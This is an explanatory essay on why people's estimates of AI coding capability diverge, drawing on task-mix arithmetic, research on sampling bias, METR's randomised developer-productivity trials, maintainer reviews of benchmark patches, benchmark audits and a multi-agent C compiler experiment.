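# How the tasks evaluators try shape their judgments of AI capability

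## How a person's own tasks can distort a capability estimate

A capability estimate is a judgment of how well an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do some kind of work. Employers use these estimates to decide what to automate, AI developers to decide how strong a new model's safeguards must be, and forecasters to predict how soon AI will match human experts. Some of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. Much of the rest comes from people's own use of the systems, but few people use them on a representative sample of the work they are judging.

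Suppose two programmers write code with the same AI model. One builds prototypes, small applications that a client will look at for a week and may then throw away. The other maintains a ten-year-old payroll system with thousands of users, undocumented exceptions and its own code style rules. The prototype builder thinks the model could replace a junior colleague, while the maintainer thinks it writes code quickly but needs supervision. Neither has been careless, and both may remember their results accurately.

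People use AI systems in different task environments. A task environment consists of the tasks, the tools, the codebase or laboratory, and the standards of success. The task mix is the share of each kind of task in a set, such as a person's working week or a test suite. The target tasks of a capability claim are the tasks the claim is about. If the claim is that a model "can do software engineering", the target tasks are software engineering in general, including work on payroll systems. Task-mix skew is the error that arises when someone assumes that results on one task mix hold for target tasks with a different mix.

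### The arithmetic

Suppose that programming consists of only two kinds of task. New-project work is software built from an empty start, which programmers call greenfield. Existing-code work, or brownfield, means changes to a mature system with history, conventions and users. A person who generalises from experience arrives at

estimate = Σ (share in my work × success rate)

where Σ means adding up over the kinds of task. The right answer for the target tasks has the same form, with the target shares in place of the person's own. Subtracting one from the other gives

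skew = Σ (my share − target share) × success rate

In an invented example, the model succeeds on 90% of new-project tasks and 40% of existing-code tasks, and the target mix is half of each.

| | New-project share | Existing-code share | Success rate seen | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype builder | 80% | 20% | 80% | +15 points |
| Maintainer | 10% | 90% | 45% | −20 points |
| Target mix | 50% | 50% | 65% | none |

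The two programmers' estimates differ by 35 points, even though the model behaves identically for both. With only two kinds of task, the skew equals the difference in the share of new-project work multiplied by the gap between the two success rates. For the prototype builder that is 0.3 × 50 = 15 points, and for the maintainer it is −0.4 × 50 = −20 points. An unusual task mix therefore skews an estimate only when the success rates differ. If the model had succeeded on 90% of both kinds of task, the programmers would have agreed, whatever they worked on. The size of the gap for real software has to be measured, for instance in the randomised trial that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran on mature projects.

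The same arithmetic makes people disagree about the pace of progress. Suppose a new version of the model raises success on existing code from 40% to 60% and changes nothing else. The gain on the target mix is 10 points, but the prototype builder sees a gain of 4 and calls the release a disappointment, while the maintainer sees a gain of 18.

More experience does not correct this error. After ten tasks the maintainer has a rough estimate of 45%, and after ten thousand the estimate is precise but still 20 points too low for the target mix. The extra evidence may even be harmful, because it gives the maintainer good reason to be confident in a number that applies only to a narrower set of tasks.

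### Four sources of skew

A person's job largely determines which tasks they try with a model. Someone who maintains a payroll system rarely starts a project from scratch, and someone whose work contains no hard, well-specified problems will never see a model solve one. Their estimate of the model's capability will be too high or too low depending on whether the model happens to be good at the tasks in their job.

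People then choose which of those tasks to hand over, based partly on how well they expect the AI to do. This is task selection. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, built it into a formula close to the one above. An ordinary benchmark score gives each question a fixed weight, but their formula uses weights that depend on the model, because people pick questions according to what they believe the model can answer. As a result, a model that is at least as good on every question can do worse in use. In their example, two models both get all arithmetic right. The weaker one can do nothing else, and its user notices and gives it only arithmetic, so it has a perfect record. The stronger one can also do multivariable calculus, though not single-variable calculus. Its user concludes that it is good at mathematics and gives it all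 three kinds of question. If these come up equally often, it gets two-thirds of them right.

The tasks a person chooses can make their estimate of a model's capability too high or too low. A user who delegates only safe jobs sees a higher success rate than the model would reach on the whole workload, while a user who tests each new model on a bug that nobody in the office could fix sees a lower one.

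Tasks also differ in what counts as success. A prototype succeeds if it runs in front of the client, but a change to the payroll system has to be mergeable, meaning that the project's maintainer would accept it as it stands. Code that runs can still fail that test because of its style, missing tests or a risk to another part of the system. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, use the example of a program that detects a rare disease to show that the measure has to depend on the use. Plain accuracy overstates how well such a program works, because one that never reported the disease would be right about nearly everybody.

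Finally, a person's estimate depends on the effort and tools they put into getting good results. Someone who types a single sentence into a chat window may see worse results than someone who gives the model the whole codebase, a way to run the tests and three attempts. Jo and Wilson write an observed score as the model's underlying ability on an item, plus terms for the phrasing of the question, the model's settings and the surrounding context, plus random error. Only the random error averages out over many tries. The other terms shift results systematically, so a person who always works with poor tools will consistently see worse results from the same model.

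Standards and tools act on the success rates themselves, which the skew formula held fixed. Once they vary, the total error has two parts:

error = Σ (my share − target share) × my success rate + Σ target share × (my success rate − target success rate)

Suppose the prototype builder counts any new program that runs as a success and so records a 90% success rate, whereas people who had to depend on those programs would record 70%. The rate for existing code stays at 40% by either standard. The correct estimate for the even mix is then 55%, so the builder's 80% is 25 points too high. Reweighting the builder's results to the even mix would lower the estimate to 65%, removing the 15 points of error due to the task mix but leaving the 10 due to the lenient standard.

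### The psychology of judging from samples

People who knew their tasks were unusual could in principle correct their estimates, but three lines of psychological research give reasons to doubt that people do. This research predates today's AI models and is not about AI.

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, K, L, N, R and V, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of the letters, since it is easier to think of words by their first letter. In another study, people listened to lists of 39 names, in which 19 famous names belonged to one sex and 20 less famous names to the other. When asked which sex had more names on the list, 80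 of 99 listeners wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Similarly, a programmer may remember the afternoon when a model wiped a database, or built a working application in ten minutes, more easily than forty routine successes, and give it more weight when judging the model. Tversky and Kahneman also quote the geographer Robert Kates, who described flood plain managers as "prisoners of their experience" because they treated recent floods as the upper limit of the losses worth worrying about.

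In *Beware of samples!* (2000), the psychologist Klaus Fiedler traced the error to a stage before memory. He argued that people can't observe a risk or an ability directly, so they have to infer it from samples, which include too much of what is close by or catches the eye. People also can't notice this and correct for it. On this view, much of what looks like faulty memory is accurate memory of a biased sample. In *The Theoretical Beauty and Fertility of Sampling Approaches*, Fiedler, Juslin and Denrell give the example of people who think murder is more common than suicide. Newspapers report more murders, so a reader who recalled every report equally well would make the same mistake. This account fits the two programmers better than availability does, because their estimates would be wrong even with perfect records.

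An experiment with sports coaches shows how a skewed sample can distort an estimate. Fiedler and Plessner (2004), in *Die Stichprobenfalle* ("The Sampling Trap"), gave 40 coaches a box of 100 cards, each describing one match of a football team. The coaches drew as many cards as they liked, but at least ten, and then estimated how often the team played well when a certain player took part. The true figure was 7 matches out of 26, or 26.9%. Half the coaches had cards sorted by whether the player had taken part, and their estimates averaged 25.2%. The other half had cards sorted by whether the team had played well, and they drew far too many of the rare good matches. In their samples, the team played well in 73.1% of the matches with the player, and their estimates averaged 63.6%. The coaches read their samples fairly accurately but, despite years of experience, did not consider how they had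 drawn them.

The experiment applies most directly to AI when people collect cases by outcome, such as by saving the model's most impressive answers or trading stories of its worst failures. It applies less directly to the maintainer, whose sample is skewed by type of task.

Warning people about a skewed sample can reduce the distortion but may not remove it. When Fiedler and Plessner asked the coaches to think again about the unequal numbers of cards in the box, the inflated average fell to 35.0%, most of the way to the true figure. In a later study, *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, Fiedler, Hofferbert and Wöllert (2018) had people rate applicants for a shared flat after hearing a recording that repeated a weak applicant's good points. Without the repetitions, the strong applicant scored about 60 out of 100 and the weak one 46. With them, people explicitly told to ignore repetition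 still rated the weak applicant higher, at 60 compared with 55 for the strong one.

Fiedler, Juslin and Denrell also explain why low estimates last. People repeat what went well and stop trying what went badly, so they have fewer chances to correct a bad first impression than a good one. A maintainer who tried a model once on a hard payroll bug, lost a day and gave up would keep a low opinion of it through several later versions.

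In *Psychology and the Representative Design of Experiments* (1956) and earlier papers, the psychologist Egon Brunswik objected to what he called a double standard in experiments. As Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage explain in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (2004), psychologists sampled people carefully but generalised freely to situations they had not sampled. Brunswik's remedy was to sample situations too. For four weeks, an experimenter followed a student through her daily routine, stopping her at random moments to ask her to estimate the size of whatever object she was looking at. The resulting 180 situations provided a basis for judging how well she estimated size in general. The same principle applies to AI evaluation. If a thousand programmers all try a model on prototypes, the sample of programmers is large but the sample of programming tasks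 is very narrow.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tests directly whether people carry beliefs about an AI from one task to another. Its 240 participants worked with a simulated AI on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, with a different fixed accuracy for each. People who ended one task with a 10-point higher estimate of the AI's accuracy began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Someone who knows that a system is good at one thing has some reason to expect more of it elsewhere, so Biswas and colleagues seem too strict in treating a complete reset as the rational response. But the carry-over is large enough to matter. If it held for the invented figures above, a person who had seen 90% success on new projects would start on existing code expecting a success rate 15 to 20 points higher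 than a person who had seen 40%.

Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 cases in which someone saw a model's answer to one question and could then revise a forecast about another. For most randomly chosen pairs the forecast did not change, but it did when the questions looked related. This tendency may still mislead people judging software work, because a prototype and a payroll fix are both called coding. Some evidence suggests that people misjudge which tasks are alike for a machine. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) cites work by Dreyfuss and Raux in which people projected human ideas of difficulty onto a language model. However, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), an experiment with AI-made diagrams, found no consistent effect of task difficulty, contrary to the researchers' expectations.

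### When both people are right

One could object that nobody in the opening example has made a mistake. The model does succeed on 80% of the prototype builder's tasks and 45% of the maintainer's. Each person's own figure is the best one for deciding whether to pay for the model or how closely to check its work, and the maintainer would make worse decisions using the "correct" 65%.

The objection is partly right. "It gets about half of what I give it right" is a claim about the speaker's own tasks, so facts about other people's software can't refute it. But the maintainer makes an error by telling a start-up that the model is not worth having, as does the prototype builder by telling a government that programmers will soon be out of work. Both are drawing general conclusions from their own tasks, and the formula gives the size of the resulting error.

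The target mix also needs justification. The half-and-half split was an assumption, and a general-purpose model has no natural list of tasks that would settle the right mix. Someone who asks whether AI can speed up a bank's software department needs a mix weighted heavily toward old code. The prototype builder's mix may be nearly right for someone who asks whether amateurs can now make their own applications. If two people don't specify the target tasks, they can agree on every fact and still argue about whether a model is "good at programming".

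When someone who builds prototypes and someone who maintains existing code disagree about an AI's capability, one way to find out why is to ask both for their success rates by kind of task. If both report roughly 90% for new projects and 40% for existing code, they disagreed because their mixes of tasks differed. If they report different rates for the same kind of task, the cause is their standards, their tools or which tasks they chose to give the AI, unless one of them is wrong about what happened.

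## A randomised trial on mature software projects

People can also be wrong about what happened on their own tasks. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers used AI tools on software they knew well. Afterwards, the programmers believed the tools had saved them a fifth of their time, but the tools had slowed them down. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The tools are now out of date, but the trial is still the clearest evidence on how well people judge AI's effect on their own work.

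### How the trial worked

METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects were about ten years old and averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Examples include the compiler for the programming language Haskell and scikit-learn, a machine-learning library (Becker, 2025, *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*).

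Each developer listed tasks they already wanted to do, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then decided at random, task by task, whether the developer could use AI. Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or completed tasks. AI can raise those counts without more work getting done, for instance by writing wordier code or by leading people to split one task into two. METR avoided this problem by having developers define their tasks in advance.

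The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. METR allowed AI on 136 of them and prohibited it on the other 110. When AI was allowed, developers could pick any tool or use none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The developers earned $150 an hour and usually recorded their screens. They logged their own working time, which included both writing a first version and making it mergeable, such as by making changes a reviewer asked for.

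Becker and colleagues estimated the effect with this equation:

log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast) + error

AI equals 1 if the developer could use AI on the task and 0 otherwise. The forecast is the developer's estimate of the time needed without AI, used as a measure of difficulty. The estimated percentage change in time, e^β − 1, was an increase of 19%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. A comparison of average times that doesn't adjust for difficulty gives an increase of 34%, but the tasks with AI were by chance slightly harder. Developers had forecast that these would take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the others.

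METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result, and offered them more money for more accurate answers.

| | Change in task time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' prediction | −38% |
| Developers' forecast beforehand | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

On these figures, a task that took 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it. The developers expected it to take 76 minutes and later believed it had taken 80. None of the machine-learning experts predicted a slowdown, though at least one economist did. The experts had read a description of the projects, so they knew the trial involved mature code. They may still have relied on earlier experiments, which had found large time savings on small, self-contained exercises.

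### Checks on the result

The lower end of the interval is close to zero. The interval is probably too narrow for maintainers in general, because all 246 tasks came from 16 people.

Becker and colleagues checked several ways in which the experiment itself could have produced the slowdown. For tasks with screen recordings, the slowdown was almost the same whether measured by the length of the recordings or by self-reported times (25%, compared with 24%). Developers who finished everything they had committed to were still 21% slower with AI, which suggests that the slowdown did not depend on developers dropping hard tasks when they could not use it. AI slowed the 44% of developers who had used Cursor before the trial about as much as it slowed the others. The one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience did work faster with AI, which could mean that the skill takes a long time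 to learn, but one person is too few to tell.

The developers were paid by the hour, so they had little reason to hurry, with or without AI. Becker said in his talk that he saw nothing in the recordings to persuade him that hourly pay made them work slowly.

### Why familiar, mature code mattered

AI use was optional, so developers who noticed it was slowing them down could have stopped. Becker and colleagues therefore count over-optimism among the likely causes of the slowdown. The other likely causes are the developers' familiarity with the code, the size of the projects, the AI's unreliability and how much undocumented knowledge the work required.

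The evidence on familiarity comes from ratings that developers gave before they knew whether they could use AI. AI slowed them down more on types of task they had often done and on tasks for which they needed little documentation. Becker and colleagues call this moderate evidence. They have ratings for only the later half of the tasks, and the subgroups are small.

Familiarity would matter because AI saves less time on tasks that a developer can already do quickly. Suppose a developer spends c minutes instructing the AI and checking its answer, which is usable with probability p. If it is not usable, the developer does the task by hand in T minutes. The expected time is c + (1 − p)T, so AI saves time only if c is less than pT. If, for illustration, c is 30 minutes and p is 40%, a maintainer who could do the task by hand in an hour needs an average of 66 minutes with AI, or 10% more. A newcomer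 who would need three hours by hand needs an average of 138 minutes, or 23% less. The AI is equally capable in both cases, but its uplift (how much better or faster people do something with AI than without it) differs.

Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the changes that Cursor generated, which is close to the invented 40%. Three-quarters said they read every line of AI-written code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. When they could use AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and another 4% waiting for it.

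Mature projects also depend on knowledge that nobody has written down. One developer compared the AI to a new contributor and complained that it made edits in the wrong places. Another knew that one line had to stay because an unusual case required it for compatibility with older versions, and found it very hard to give a model this kind of background.

The maintainer of jsdom, who took part in the trial, had similar trouble. jsdom reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript and has just over a million lines of code. The maintainer worked through 19 tasks, nine of them with AI, over about a month of weekends. When asked to write tests, the AI ignored conventions visible in neighbouring files, such as linking each test to the bug it covered, so the maintainer had to keep checking the output and refining the instructions. One batch of tests took four hours and twenty minutes instead of the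 forecast one hour. On another task, a Gemini model kept adding a constant that is not in the relevant web standard.

The jsdom maintainer thought that such lapses in style would hardly matter in a new or throwaway project. That is plausible, but the trial can't confirm it. The developers' ratings could show something about familiarity, which varied from task to task, but all of the projects were large and mature. For comparison, Becker and colleagues point to earlier experiments, including one in which people wrote a very basic web server 56% faster with AI. Those people also had older tools, less knowledge of the code and an easier standard to meet, so the age of the code is only one of several possible reasons for the difference.

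### Misjudging one's own tasks

The developers were judging AI's effect on the tasks they had just done, so there was no task-mix skew, but their estimate was still 39 percentage points away from the measured effect. They misread a fair sample, unlike the football coaches in Fiedler and Plessner's experiment, who read a skewed sample fairly accurately.

One reason may be that developers see how long a task took with AI but have to imagine how long it would have taken without it. If the work feels easy, it may seem to have gone quickly. Some participants said that working with AI took less effort, although others noticed no difference, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. The jsdom maintainer found some repetitive tasks more engaging with AI, because getting the agent to do everything became a kind of game, but did not think AI made them any faster.

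The developers were much better at comparing tasks. Their forecasts correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it). AI did not slow them down on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of the time, and the less they expected it to save, the more it slowed them down. They had a reasonable idea of which tasks suited AI best, but overestimated how much it would help.

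This kind of misjudgment can add to task-mix skew or cancel it. If AI cut the time for new projects by 30%, a maintainer who mistakenly felt a 20% saving on old code and expected the same on new projects would be 10 points off. A maintainer who correctly recognised that AI had made work on old code 19% slower, and expected the same on new projects, would be 49 points off.

Knowing about the gap may make people more cautious. In METR's (2026) survey of workers, METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any subgroup, possibly because they had these results in mind.

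### The follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025. By then many developers were using coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a whole task with little supervision. But Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the new data were an unreliable measure of AI's effect.

The second trial covered 57 developers, 143 projects and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and their tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new recruits, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect.

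METR (2026) thinks these figures probably understate the benefit of AI, mainly because of task selection. This selection began before anyone had submitted a task. A growing share of developers did not want to take part because they would have had to do about half of their tasks without AI. Those who expected the most from AI had the most reason to decline.

The developers who joined chose which tasks to submit. Between 30% and 50% of them said they were withholding some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

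METR could randomise only the tasks that developers submitted. Randomisation made the tasks with AI comparable to the tasks without it, but it could not make either group resemble the tasks that developers had kept back. The two groups later became less comparable because some developers were less likely to finish a task if they could not use AI on it, and one developer finished none of the tasks without AI.

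In an invented example, a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each without AI, and AI saves 5% on each. A tenth task takes 20 hours without AI and two hours with it. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to about 19, a saving of half. If the developer withholds the tenth task, the measured saving is 5%. Even if the developer submitted it, METR's equation would give a saving of only about 24%, because it averages the proportional change per task, without giving long tasks extra weight. METR says that selection affected a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but in this example leaving out one task in ten hides most of the benefit.

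The blogger TFD (2026) looked for signs of this in METR's released data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. The time saving was 6% overall, but 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, compared with 5% on the rest. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and resembled the most favourable cases in the data, which raised the estimate to about 20%. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favour a high estimate and gave no confidence intervals. The estimate could still be too low if the missing tasks were unlike any that developers submitted.

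Selection affected the first trial too, though probably less. One participant said they had held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI, and had left out large, open-ended work on new projects because it was hard to package for the study. The 19% slowdown is still a fair measure for the tasks in the trial, but those tasks were not a random sample of the developers' work.

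METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Developers were now compensated less for doing half of their tasks without AI, so more of them probably refused to take part or withheld tasks. METR thinks that rising expectations of AI were the main cause, but the pay and the tools changed at the same time, so it is unclear exactly how much each contributed. The pay cut also makes it harder to compare the returning developers' results with those from the first trial.

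Coding agents also made time hard to measure, because developers often started another task while an agent worked on the first. Someone who runs three agents for an hour and finishes three tasks could log an hour for each, which would make AI look three times slower than it was. Logging only the minutes spent typing instructions would leave out the time spent watching and checking. METR regards these developers' recorded times as unreliable and is considering other designs, such as giving everyone the same fixed task.

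### Did newer projects benefit more?

The new recruits worked on a wider range of projects than the original group, including newer, smaller and less mature ones. Their estimated time saving was 4%, compared with 18% for the returning developers. We would expect the opposite if AI helped much more with new projects than with mature code. However, the difference is only about one standard error, based on a rough calculation from the two intervals, so it could easily be due to chance.

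The comparison is also a poor test of whether the age of the code matters, because only some of the recruits' projects were new or small. The returning developers had already been through one trial, with training in Cursor and regular tips on using it, and had agreed to come back for a third of the original pay. Task selection may also have hidden a real difference. If AI helps most with new-project work, developers had the strongest reason to keep those tasks out of the trial. The follow-up therefore doesn't support a simple contrast between new and mature code, but it is too weak to rule one out.

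### Evidence on newer tools

Both trials predate the tools of late 2026. Developers completed most of the first trial's tasks in February and March 2025, and METR reported on the second trial in February 2026. METR then thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, but considered its data very weak evidence for how much.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses field data up to March 2026 from 718 firms, many of which adopted AI coding tools at different times. After firms adopted coding agents, their developers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more changes for review. The number of tasks and projects that firms completed did not clearly rise, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, and more of the changes needed revision. The study was not a randomised trial, so its estimates rest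 on the assumption that firms that adopted the tools early would otherwise have developed like those that adopted them late or not at all. The results suggest that AI could also feel faster than it is because developers see the extra code straight away, while someone else often does the extra reviewing.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) reports a small pilot with newer models. Participants had eight hours to speed up a script that fine-tunes (further trains) an AI model. METR randomly assigned each of them one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. Because everyone had the same task, nobody could withhold tasks that suited AI best. But everyone also had AI, so the pilot can't show how much either model helped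 compared with working without AI. Work on a single script is also weak evidence about maintaining a million lines of code.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 54 computer science students to build a new project, a small web game, with either a coding agent or a chatbot that gave only short, generic pieces of code. The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but they scored much lower on questions about how their own code worked. When all the students then had to extend their games without the agent, the agent group did only slightly better. The experiment used GPT-4.1, an older model, and had no group without AI, so it does not show how much time AI saves on new projects. But it suggests that people who build software with an agent learn less about it, and so may not become as fast at changing it by hand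 as METR's maintainers were.

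## New projects, existing code and what maintainers accept

METR's trial could not show whether AI did badly because the code was old and large or because the maintainers were strict. One way to separate the two causes is to grade the same AI-written change twice, once with automatic tests and once by human review. The task and the code stay the same, so any difference between the grades comes from the standard of success.

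### Automatic tests and human review

In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* reported a comparison of this kind, using 18 tasks from two projects in METR's trial. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, which has 8 million lines of code, and three from hypothesis, which has 100,000. The tasks had taken maintainers 1.3 hours on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each task without seeing the tests the human author had written for it. It passed all of a task's tests in 38% of attempts, give or take 19 percentage points.

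METR then reviewed 15 of the agent's changes by hand, four of which had passed the tests. None of the 15 was mergeable.

| Defect | Changes that failed the tests (11) | Changes that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems | 64% | 50% |

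A change that passed the tests usually did its main job, but it was about as likely to have the other defects as the changes that failed. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of the four passing changes mergeable, about a third of the time the original work had taken. The average for all 15 changes was 42 minutes. These are rough guesses by METR's staff, who were not the projects' maintainers, and four changes is a very small sample.

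A success rate of zero, which counts only mergeable changes, also makes the agent look less useful than it was. If the 26-minute figure is right, a maintainer who started from one of those four changes would still save time, as long as instructing the agent and finding the faults took less than about 50 minutes.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes a larger comparison with real maintainers. The comparison used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 reported issues from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check its patch (its proposed edits). Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest of them Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written a patch.

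The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR used that figure as the baseline, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would get an adjusted score of 50%. The adjustment narrowed the gap between the models' test scores and the maintainers' acceptance rates from 35 points to about 24. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

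The tests and the maintainers judged the same patches, so none of this gap is due to differences in the mix of tasks. A programmer who checks only whether the tests pass would count about twice as many successes for these models as a maintainer would.

The true acceptance rate could be lower than METR's figures because METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, a defect in nearly all of the changes in the 2025 review. It could also be higher, because the models had only one attempt, whereas human contributors revise their work after a review. METR therefore does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing mergeable patches, and it expects that better instructions would fix many of the quality problems.

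### Why OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having software engineers remove badly designed problems from an earlier benchmark, but stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the reasons. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required one particular implementation. In one case, they imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. Other tests checked for features that the description had left out.

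The flawed problems amount to about 82 of the 500, or 16%. A model that solved everything else would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%, so the benchmark had little room left to show progress.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. Its GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of certain problems or their solutions, sometimes word for word. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning included a detail from the project's later release notes. The tests required that detail, but the task description did not mention it.

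Maintainers in METR's study looked at 31 failed patches covering 27 issues, and METR reports only one issue where overly strict tests had rejected a valid patch. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding, because OpenAI picked problems that a strong model kept failing, which is where faulty tests should be most common, while METR's sample included weaker models whose patches may simply have been wrong.

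OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit, which estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. If every broken task were impossible, no model could score above about 70%, so the model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of them. Some of the broken tasks had tests so thin that an incomplete fix could pass.

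### FrontierCode and the maintainer's standard

Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark that tests whether a model's code is fit to merge. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes the first version, which had 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. The projects' maintainers wrote the tasks and the grading criteria, spending more than 40 hours on each task. The instructions are deliberately short, so the model has to work out many of the project's conventions from the code. METR's maintainers had found this kind of background hard to give an AI.

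Some of the criteria are blockers, meaning that a maintainer would refuse a change that failed them. A change that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other change scores the weighted share of all the criteria it meets. Ordinary tests check whether the code works. Other checks confirm that the model's own tests fail on the unrepaired code, as they should, and that the model changed no more of the project than allowed. A language model judges readability and style.

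One task asks for a new function that prints every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning, then printed the remaining lines the old way. The output is the same, but if someone later changed where the function sends its text, only the first line would go to the new place. Someone building a prototype would have no reason to care, but the maintainer would not accept the change until this was fixed.

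Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, published in October 2026, uses more projects and stricter criteria. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code than those in version 1.1, and its codebases are 25% larger.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
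| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

The two strongest models scored about 10 points lower on the harder tasks, and the other two scored about 26 points lower. Someone comparing Opus 5.5 and SWE-2 would find them close to equal on tasks like those in version 1.1, but would find one almost twice as good as the other on tasks like those in version 2.0. The two versions differ in both the size of the changes and the strictness of the grading, so we can't tell from the scores which matters more.

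In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a score of 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0. The share of its changes that a maintainer would merge must be at least that high, because a change that clears every blocker can still lose marks for style, and no change can score more than 100%. If Fable's acceptable changes earned 85% of the marks on average, about 58% of its attempts would have been acceptable.

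The score is also a poor guide to everyday maintenance, because Cognition designed the tasks to be difficult. Human contributors might not score 100% either, since the maintainers in METR's study rejected almost a third of the patches that their own projects had merged. Cognition says that in 80% of the tasks the reference solution differs from the change the project originally accepted, often because reviewers had found edge cases that the original change missed. The benchmark may therefore set a higher standard for models than maintainers set for people.

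### A C compiler from an empty start

One of AI's most impressive results on new projects is a C compiler, a program that translates code written in the language C into instructions a processor can run. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the compiler in two weeks with almost no human intervention. They produced 100,000 lines of code at a cost of just under $20,000.

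Carlini specified what the compiler had to do and left most of the design to the agents. They had to write it from scratch in Rust, without outside components, and it had to support several kinds of processor and compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. It also had to be compatible with GCC, a long-established C compiler. That requirement settled many questions about how the compiler should behave, and compiler developers had already written large collections of tests to check that behavior.

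Carlini spent most of the effort on tests and other feedback, reasoning that the agents would solve the wrong problem if the tests were faulty. When the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, all 16 got stuck on the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini then used GCC to compile most of the kernel's files and the new compiler to compile the rest. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault lay in the files the new compiler had handled, so each agent could look for a different bug.

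The finished compiler can build a working Linux kernel for three processor families, as well as large programs such as the PostgreSQL database. It passes 99% of most compiler test suites. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Willison quotes a review by Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM. Lattner called Claude's compiler "a competent textbook implementation".

The compiler also has serious limitations. The programs it produces run less efficiently than those GCC produces with every optimisation switched off. It relies on GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs, because the agents could not make their own version small enough. Carlini judged the Rust code reasonable but well below an expert's standard.

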